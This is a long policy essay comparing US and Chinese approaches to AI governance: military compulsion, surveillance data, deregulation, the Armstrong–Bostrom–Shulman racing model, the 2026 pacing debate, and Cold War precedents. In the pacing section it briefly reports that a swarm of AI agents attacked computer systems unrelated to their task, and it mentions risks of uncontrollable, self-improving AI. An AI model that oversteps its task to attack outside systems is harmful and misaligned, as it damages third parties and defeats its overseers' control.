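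The PLA may not need the cooperation of Chinese AI laboratories. Probasco and colleagues found signs that it is using Chinese large language models, and many leading ones are open-weight, so a military can adapt them without asking their makers. The Pentagon can do the same with any open model, though the strongest American models are not open.

Rosen reports that commentary linked to the Chinese state presented the Anthropic dispute as evidence that America's AI industry is unstable and confirmation that military-civil fusion gives China an institutional advantage. She doesn't name the commentators, and people close to a government have every reason to praise its system. They could have drawn the opposite lesson from the same events, since the Pentagon had relied on a private company's model it considered excellent and lost it through its own decision.

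### Would compulsion give the military better AI?

The United States found other suppliers without compelling any company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. According to the blog Live in the Future, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, soon agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude had previously been the only model. These contracts ended the Pentagon's dependence on a single supplier, which had been its real weakness.

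A supporter of compulsion can answer that eight willing companies cannot replace the best one. Some officials told Axios that Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for national defence. If one company had a far better model than all the others and refused to sell it, the military could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. The companies might also refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that their employers could face the kind of revolt Google faced in 2018.

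Even then, Washington would not have to copy China, because the Defense Production Act has given it a power to compel companies since 1950. Congress could clarify how the act applies to AI. The government can also use threats to make companies comply without a formal order. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

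Compulsion also works better for goods like artillery shells than for AI models. An officer can check whether a shell from an unwilling factory meets the specification. Tests of an AI model are much less conclusive, and its developers have to keep improving it. Michael's case against Anthropic was that the military can't safely rely on a model whose maker it doesn't trust. If he is right, relying on a model whose maker was forced to supply it would be even less safe.

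## Do weaker privacy and safety rules give a country an advantage?

State direction and compulsory military work would give Washington more power over AI companies, but under other versions of the claim that the US must match China, Washington would restrain them less. Some people argue that a state that watches its citizens can supply its AI companies with better data than one that protects privacy. Others argue that American safety rules must be no more burdensome than China's, because every extra rule slows American developers and helps Chinese ones catch up.

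### Data from a watched population

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, popularized the data argument. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he wrote that researchers had already made the main discoveries in deep learning, which trains large networks on examples and underlies most modern AI. He expected future success to depend on applying those discoveries, and therefore on having the most data. He compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. Most of his examples were commercial, such as mobile payments, food delivery and shared bicycles.

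A May 2019 presentation to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, described surveillance as one of the "first-and-best customers" for AI and mass surveillance as a "killer application" for deep learning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, obtained the slides through a freedom of information request. The slides were not a recommendation, and the commission's final report in 2021 called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent".

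Surveillance could help AI companies by producing data and by making the police a large customer. Companies could profit from the sales even if the data were useless, so evidence that police contracts help them does not show that the data helps them.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, separates the effect of government data from the effect of government money and contacts. The economists studied Chinese facial recognition companies that had won contracts from public security agencies, some with many surveillance cameras and others with few. Either kind of contract brings a company money and official contacts, but only an agency with many cameras can give it a lot of video. The economists compared the companies' software releases before and after their contracts. Companies that worked for agencies with many cameras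 went on to develop substantially more software for private customers than companies that worked for agencies with few. A company can reuse police data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao asked whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. Because something else might raise both unrest and police spending, the economists also used the weather, which affects protest turnout but has little to do with police budgets. In places that had already bought more of the technology, good protest weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts produced about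 49% more software in the following two years and became more likely to export. The economists found no measurable harm to companies without contracts.

This is good evidence that surveillance helped one Chinese industry. But the 49% combines the effects of data, government money and government demand, and a democracy could supply the money and demand by buying something other than surveillance. A count of software products is also a poor measure of their quality. Both studies compare Chinese companies with one another, so they can't show how far surveillance put China ahead of the United States.

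### From faces to language

Facial recognition improves with many pictures of the same people, taken from different angles and matched to their names. The police have such pictures, but private companies mostly do not. Language models, however, learn mainly from text and computer code, and street video adds little. Companies in both countries can collect text from the public internet. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and on text written by other models.

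Private messages would add informal conversation to the training data, but even a billion more everyday messages would not teach a model to prove theorems. Chinese laboratories already train on the outputs of American models, which suggests that the state does not hold the data they most want.

The data argument is probably stronger in medicine and robotics, where useful data is scarce and scattered among many owners. A government that could order every hospital to hand over its scans might speed up medical AI. But a democracy could pool anonymous records or pay patients and hospitals to take part. It is therefore doubtful that there is no other way to get the advantage, as the matching claim's third premise holds.

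Relaxing American privacy law would not reproduce the Chinese arrangement that Beraja and his colleagues studied. To do that, the US government would have to surveil Americans itself and give the recordings to contractors. China also restricts companies' use of personal data through its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, although the state keeps broad access to that data. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2021.

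Tim Hwang proposed a different response in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He accepted that authoritarian governments may find it easier to collect data, but argued that the importance of data can change because research funding influences which techniques advance. Democracies could therefore favour techniques that need less personal data, such as learning from a handful of examples, training in simulations, and learning from private records without exposing them.

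AI has moved somewhat in this direction since 2020, though mostly because companies found such techniques useful. China can use them too, so Hwang's strategy works better for removing a rival's advantage than for gaining one.

### China as an argument against regulation

American companies and politicians have used competition with China to oppose several kinds of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives an early example from antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Beijing evidently did not think large technology companies needed protection from antitrust enforcement, since it fined Alibaba in 2021 for abusing its market power.

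Opponents of state AI laws soon made the same argument. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China, but the Senate removed it. OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could "undermine" national security, Abiri notes, and Google asked for federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state ones.

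The dispute has since narrowed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's June proposal to write the main state safety laws into federal law and only then pre-empt the states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and supports leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. These companies now disagree mainly about who should write the rules and how strict they should be.

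In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz applied the argument to safety requirements, saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But he was comparing against Europe's rules, and a rule can be lighter than those without being heavier than China's.

### What each country requires before release

China has stricter rules than the United States for releasing a chatbot to the public. Its filing process requires developers to get approval before a release, which no American federal law does. In November 2026, however, President Trump told CBS that he did not want regulations that would put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

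American states have begun to require disclosure from AI developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly apply to the largest developers, according to a summary in the trade publication The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Stage | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Exempt from the generative AI rules | No approval needed; California requires large developers to report on risks from internal use |
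| Public launch | Required tests, then a filing that the regulator must accept | No approval needed; California requires a published safety framework and a report on the new model |
| After launch | Labels on AI-generated output | Serious incidents reported within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |

The comparison depends partly on the type of risk. China's tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public, whereas American state laws focus on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Trump is therefore closer to the truth if he means rules against catastrophic risks or limits on what laboratories do internally.

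China has also softened its rules to help its companies. Abiri notes that regulators dropped a broader licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accurate output from their 2023 draft. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Still, if American regulation only had to be no heavier than China's, Washington could test every public chatbot before launch.

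### Does deregulation buy a lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but thinks deregulation would make a country safer only if its lead lasted, if rules slowed innovation considerably, and if being ahead brought more security than the missing safeguards would have.

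He doubts that a lead can last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a percentage gap on a test shrinks as both countries' models approach full marks, so Epoch AI's seven-month average lag is a better measure of the lead. Each American advantage is brief, but American laboratories have kept replacing it with a new one. A rule that slowed them could shorten the lead.

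Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that such rules, if well designed, can prompt inventions that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But an effect that is small for a carmaker over ten years may not be small for an AI laboratory whose lead is a few months. China's own record is more relevant. Its laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite having to test and file their public chatbots. This suggests that laboratories can undergo moderate checks before release and remain competitive, though a follower with few chips may have less to lose from such checks than a leader.

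Abiri's case is strongest on security. He expects cyberattacks and automated disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that people can't control. An unsafe American model could harm Americans in all of these ways even if China were years behind, and foreign attackers might use the model themselves. Racing ahead therefore does not protect a country from its own products, though a domestic safety rule would still leave it exposed to a dangerous Chinese model.

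He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

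A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
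2. The follower can win instead by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It can then expect about *s* − *d*.
3. Cutting safety pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as saying that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level above *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

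Capability and safety are in the same units, so *d* is the lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. The table shows the chance of a safe outcome if the leader is six months ahead.

| Delay needed for complete safety | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% |
| 5 years | 10% | 20% |

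The times are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree about the American lead can disagree about regulation. A country that is six months ahead can make its AI safe and keep its lead if the work takes three months, but not if it takes five years. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that better information about capabilities can increase it too, since a team that knows how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

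The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, which Abiri disputes, and that one team wins outright. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the second assumption. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a small lead would not bring domination, *e* is lower and rivals have less reason to cut safety. Countries can also negotiate agreements and slow each other down with export controls, which the teams in the model cannot do.

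### The dispute over pacing in late 2026

Delay could matter a great deal if a lead is only months long and AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in 2023, when he told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. He still opposes a pause, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

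His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He argued that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to make AI considerably safer.

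The administration answered by pointing to China. Trump said he worried about giving up America's edge and that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). David Sacks told the leading companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop pretending they needed permission, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*. Sacks's reply overlooks why a company might want a law. A laboratory that slows down alone could lose its customers to an American competitor long before it lost anything to China.

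On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. The waiting period is meant to stop AI from building its successors faster than people can check them.

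Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are his model's middle estimates, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

Dan Wang estimates that the American lead is six to nine months. If he is right and China does not slow down at all, the wait would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and between two-fifths and five-sixths by the later milestone. If the lead is only about three months, as Raschka estimates, the United States could fall slightly behind. It is therefore reasonable to worry that a delay would use up much of the lead, even if the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's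 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is too strong.

China might slow down too. *America First*, an essay on open models, suggests that pacing American AI would probably also slow open models elsewhere. One likely reason is that Chinese laboratories learn from the outputs of American models. But the proposed wait applies only to using a model to improve its successors. If the developer could still sell the model, a Chinese laboratory could start training on its outputs before the wait ended.

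According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic benefits from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but Rhodium Group also projects that strict enforcement would greatly widen the gap in compute.

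Lifland thinks this is not enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei both take competition with China seriously, but they disagree mainly about how long safety work will take, which also determines the result in the table above.

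*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in November Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. This was his main objection, and it had little to do with China. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies that make small custom models cannot. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October he had criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model.

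He has a point about that threshold. GPT-4 was already well above it in 2023, and more companies will be able to afford such a model as computing gets cheaper. But Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies with low revenue, as New York does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Anthropic, which he says is winning the commercial race. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

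Trump's position leaves some room for regulation. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". Ten days later, in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet on Lifland's estimates, even a 90-day wait would probably meet the condition Trump gave CBS, because the United States would still be ahead of China or close behind it.

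Congress has not passed any of this into law. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and promised to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Continuing the 14-day wait as AI takes over more of its own development would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

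## What did the United States and the Soviet Union copy from each other in the Cold War?

The Cold War left a record of what two rivals copied from each other and how it turned out, which is useful because nobody can fully test in advance how Chinese methods would work in America. For four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union studied each other's technology. Officials in both countries sometimes concluded that their rival's system gave it an advantage, and they were sometimes wrong about what the rival had.

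### The bomb and the state monopoly

The American government took charge of a whole technology before the Cold War began, and it did not copy the idea from the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project, which today's proposals for a national AI project usually invoke, began because scientists feared that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, against an original estimate of $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

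The Manhattan Project's payroll peaked at 125,310 people in mid-1944, according to a once-secret personnel report examined in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). But people kept leaving, and Wellerstein estimates that the project had to employ about half a million in all to build the wartime bombs. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workforce turned over each month, and three people resigned for every one dismissed. The Soviet project used about 600,000 people, according to estimates Wellerstein has seen, and he suspects that fewer of them could quit.

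Most of the money the United States spent on the atomic bomb went to factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and other research and development at less than 8% of the $1.9 billion spent through 1945. The physicists succeeded, but the project is stronger evidence that a government can build fast than that it can choose research directions better than private laboratories.

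Soviet leaders copied the American atomic bomb. Walter McDougall's history of the space age, *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), says that a 28-year-old physicist, G. N. Flyorov, warned Stalin during the war that American research had become secret. Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the Manhattan Project, later supplied detailed descriptions of the bomb's design. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a near copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Moscow did not need to borrow American institutions to match this capability, because the Soviet state could already order such a project.

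After the war, Washington put the production of nuclear fuel under state ownership, an arrangement that looked much more Soviet. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the "exclusive owner" of all but small research facilities for producing fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors. The commission also owned the material. Private contractors could run its plants but not own them. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the lab, says someone once called this monopoly an island of socialism in a free enterprise economy.

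*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock 2010), attributes the monopoly to the government's wish to keep atomic technology secret and continue making weapons as relations with Moscow worsened. The United States was not imitating the Soviet Union. Rivals can end up with similar institutions because they face the same problem.

Eight years later, the same rivalry led Congress to loosen state control. By the early 1950s, American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to build practical nuclear power stations. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, warned that if the Soviet Union won the "nuclear power race", countries that needed electricity would gravitate towards it. Company representatives told Congress that industry could make progress only if the government shared more technical information.

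Fear of losing to the Soviet Union's centrally planned economy led the United States to loosen central control of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave them access to the information they needed. The government kept title to the fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

Some members of Congress drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the commission build six pilot power plants itself, each with a different design. Their supporters said that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Opponents denied that the country had lost its lead and said that private industry would move faster, and the bill narrowly failed.

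The United States went on to build more nuclear power capacity than any other country. This does not settle who was right in 1956, because the commission subsidised the early private plants and the most successful American reactor type came out of the navy's submarine programme. Haste also caused problems. Walker and Wellock describe how the commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and how the priority it gave to promotion gradually undermined public confidence. In 1956 it approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own safety advisers, and part of the reactor's fuel melted ten years later.

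### Sputnik and the new agencies

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his spokesmen presented it as proof that communism was the better system, and many Americans half believed them. In November, Khrushchev predicted that Soviet output per person would overtake America's within fifteen years.

The technical gap was smaller than it looked. The Soviet rocket was huge, presumably because its designers had built it to carry a primitive two-ton atomic bomb. Rocket engineers in both countries said they could have launched a satellite years earlier if military and political leaders had let them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler recalls in *The Wrong Road to Space* (1985), his review of McDougall's book for *Reason*, that the US Army even sent inspectors to stop Wernher von Braun's team from "accidentally" orbiting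 a satellite, because the government wanted the first one to be civilian. The Soviet lead therefore came partly from an American decision about priorities.

President Dwight Eisenhower did not believe that American science was failing, but he could not ignore the alarm. In 1958 his administration and Congress made several changes:

- The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which at first ran the country's space programmes on an interim basis.
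- Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) out of an older and much smaller aviation research body.
- The National Defense Education Act paid for the study of science, engineering and foreign languages.
- A reorganisation of the Pentagon gave the defence secretary control over the armed services' research.

Soviet success clearly prompted these measures, but only some resembled Soviet ones. Eisenhower's science advisers wanted a civilian space agency so that the American programme would look open and peaceful beside the secretive Soviet one. One alternative was a cabinet-level Department of Science, which struck some people as socialist. NASA also came to rely heavily on private firms. Its predecessor had spent 2% of its money on contractors, while NASA spent most of its money on them during the Apollo programme.

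Americans discussed copying the Soviet Union most openly when they debated schools. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear reactor programme, urged the country to copy Russian education. James Conant, a former president of Harvard, warned Eisenhower against crash programmes and said that the country would need "not more Einsteins, but more Washingtons and Madisons". Eisenhower sided with Conant. He limited the education programme to seven years and insisted that the federal government would assist local schools without controlling them.

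Many supporters of the education act had wanted federal money for schools long before Sputnik, but bills had repeatedly failed because of disputes over racial segregation and Catholic schools. An education lobbyist admitted that the bill's best hope was for the Russians to "shoot off something else". Enough opponents changed their minds to pass it, and Congress added $60 million for vocational students, although their training had little to do with rockets. An official who hears today that China makes a policy necessary might reasonably ask how long the policy's advocates have wanted it.

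Eisenhower's response to Sputnik was cheap by later standards, with his first budget after the launch rising by only 1.5%. The large increase in spending came after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961 and President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the Moon. Apollo cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year it took 2.2% of federal spending, more than double the Manhattan Project's highest share.

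Apollo is the strongest Cold War evidence that a democracy can beat a centrally planned rival through a large state programme. Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, while the Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. The United States won without copying how the Soviet programme was organised. Perhaps unexpectedly, NASA was the one with a single clear goal and firm central management, while rival Soviet design bureaus fought over money and rocket engines.

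Drexler, a director of a society that promoted space settlement, considered Apollo a failure. NASA flew straight to the Moon in what he called a "special-purpose stunt machine" instead of building a space station and learning to assemble spacecraft in orbit. The government scrapped the equipment soon afterwards. His criticism is fair if the aim was to open space to lasting use, but Kennedy chose the Moon mainly to win a public victory over the Soviet Union.

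### The cybernetics alarm

In the early 1960s some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use computers to make central planning work. They worried about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field in 1948. Soviet ideologists first denounced it as a capitalist pseudoscience but changed their minds after Stalin's death. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the tools for building communism.

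CIA analysts closely followed Soviet work on cybernetics. In October 1962, White House aide Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy, in a memorandum quoted by the historian Slava Gerovitch, that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have self-teaching computers controlling whole industries, and that if America continued to neglect the field, "we are finished". His warning is probably the closest Cold War precedent for the claim that the United States must match China's governance model to compete on AI, because he was writing about learning machines and thought the Soviet political system was especially able to use them.

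The Soviet Union never built the network that might have justified the alarm. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, proposed linking thousands of local computer centres to a national system that would help manage the economy. In 1970 the Politburo, the Party's highest body, approved only a much reduced version. Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that ministries and other agencies obstructed the plan because they were competing for money and control. A system that showed Moscow their real output would have weakened them.

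President Kennedy's science adviser responded by convening a panel of experts to study the threat, but Washington did not adopt a national cybernetics plan. In the same month as Schlesinger's memorandum, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider arrived at ARPA to run a new computing programme, which gave universities and companies money and a good deal of freedom. That programme led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which made its first connection in 1969.

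The alarm may not have caused this work, even though the dates coincide. The Pentagon wanted better computers for military command, and Licklider had been thinking about interactive computing for years. But fear of Soviet technology after Sputnik helped create ARPA, the agency that paid for the network. The government funded the network without planning an economy around it.

The CIA mistook a Soviet ambition for a likely capability. Analysts today could make the same mistake about Beijing's target of 90% "deep integration" of AI by 2030, because a target is not evidence that factories will meet it. The comparison is limited because Soviet computers lagged well behind American ones, while Chinese laboratories already sell models only months behind the frontier.

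### Moscow copies IBM

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its software. IBM spent about $5 billion on it, more than twice what the Manhattan Project cost, without adjusting for inflation. IBM was a private company using its own money, which it expected to earn back from customers.

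Soviet institutes had designed some excellent computers, but many were incompatible with one another and had little software. In December 1967 the leadership ordered a unified family of machines. Over the next two years officials decided to base it on IBM's System/360, and other Soviet bloc countries joined the project. Several leading Soviet designers objected. The Soviets could instead have worked with the British manufacturer ICL, which might have given their engineers legitimate help. But IBM's system had far more software, and Soviet users hoped to run it without paying for it.

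The first of the new machines left Soviet factories in about 1972, after IBM had introduced the System/370. Soviet engineers had to figure out how each American product worked, find components that could do the same job and adapt the software, so they finished at about the time IBM moved on to a newer one. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, later called the Soviet decision to copy the System/360 America's greatest victory of the Cold War.

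That is an overstatement. The copied machines gave the Soviet bloc a common standard and thousands of useful computers. A Soviet design might have fared no better, since unreliable components and poor maintenance would have hampered it too. Copying was a sensible way to catch up cheaply, but a much less suitable way to take the lead.

Copying IBM's computers also did not give the Soviet Union the organisation behind them. An American company could call a service engineer if its IBM computer broke down and could threaten to buy from a competitor if it was dissatisfied, so IBM had strong reasons to keep its customers happy. A Soviet factory usually had to take the machine planners allocated. The Soviet Union matched some of IBM's technical capability while leaving its own governance model mostly unchanged.

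### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He did not wait for Moscow to agree. The United States had a working programme, and it destroyed its weapons stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban, opened for signature in 1972, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it.

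The administration's reasons were mostly practical. Nuclear weapons already allowed the United States to deter an attack, and commanders could not rely on biological weapons because their effects depended on the weather. A rich country with a large nuclear arsenal also had little to gain by showing poorer countries how to make biological weapons, which are much cheaper than nuclear ones.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

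Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their biological weapons programme too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that false information from American double agents had encouraged this belief. If he is right, Soviet officials were trying to match a programme the United States had already ended.

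The United States therefore declined to match a serious rival's effort for about twenty years, and there is no sign that it lost any influence or military advantage as a result. It was safe mainly because it had another way to deter an attack, not because of the treaty, which had no inspections and which Moscow broke on a huge scale. The example would be much less reassuring for a technology that could give the cheating side a decisive lead, as some people expect of self-improving AI. The example also concerns a weapon rather than a form of government, so it bears on the matching claim only indirectly.

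### Technocracy or restraint

Historians disagree about how much competition with the Soviet Union changed the American state. McDougall argues that Sputnik pushed the United States towards technocracy, which he defines as "the institutionalization of technological change for state purpose" (quoted in FPRI's *The Heavens and the Earth*). In his view, the Soviet Union reached space first because it was the first technocracy, and the United States then adopted much of the same approach to defend a different way of life.

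He describes a ratchet in which a foreign threat gives the government a new task and agencies compete for the budget that comes with it. The winning agency finds allies in Congress and industry and can survive long after the threat has faded. Eisenhower tried to prevent this by making his measures small or temporary, but Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had fewer doubts. Johnson told an interviewer that people had started asking why a government that could send a man to the Moon could not provide medical care for their grandmothers.

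McDougall's critics object mainly to the weight he puts on the Soviet example. Drexler says he plays down other causes of centralisation, including the New Deal, President Roosevelt's expansion of federal power in the 1930s. A reviewer points out that the Manhattan Project and the German rocket programme had shown what large state projects could do before the Soviet Union expanded in space. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* describes the Manhattan Project as the organisational model for later American "big science". By 1957, Washington therefore had an American example of state-managed technology and hardly needed a Soviet one, although Sputnik does explain why Congress paid for more of it.

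Aaron Friedberg's *In the shadow of the garrison state* (2000) emphasises how much the United States refused to do. The title refers to the garrison state that Harold Lasswell feared. In a 1941 article, he expected its specialists in violence to need modern skills in management and propaganda as well as fighting. He offered the idea as a picture to test against events and did not claim it was inevitable.

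Friedberg argues that Americans' suspicion of state power, which the Constitution built into their institutions, prevented this outcome. For instance, Congress rejected President Truman's proposal for universal military training, and the armed forces came to buy most weapons from private companies instead of making them in government arsenals. He also thinks this restraint helped the country compete, because it left the economy freer to grow. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, a reading guide to the book, contrasts this with a Soviet system that stagnated and spent so much on its military that it eventually collapsed.

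American restraint may have other explanations. Domin (2002), in a largely favourable review, also mentions geography and the relative lack of a military threat. Hintze had made a similar point about England. The United States was also rich enough to pay for a large military without planning its whole economy. Its restraint also had limits, since the government drafted young men until 1973, investigated the loyalty of federal employees and kept millions of documents secret.

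McDougall and Friedberg both think that the Cold War created strong pressure for a larger state, and neither welcomes it. McDougall's chapters on Eisenhower could even support Friedberg's argument, because they describe a president who tried at every step to limit what he was creating. The two disagree partly because McDougall compares the United States after Sputnik with the country it had been before, and finds much more state direction, while Friedberg compares it with the garrison state it might have become, and finds much less.

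Apollo fits both accounts. The government chose the goal, set the deadline and paid for the work, which is technocracy in McDougall's sense, while private firms built most of the equipment and went on selling to other customers. The programme also strengthened private industry. NASA and the air force were the main buyers of early integrated circuits, and their orders helped manufacturers cut prices until ordinary companies could afford the chips.

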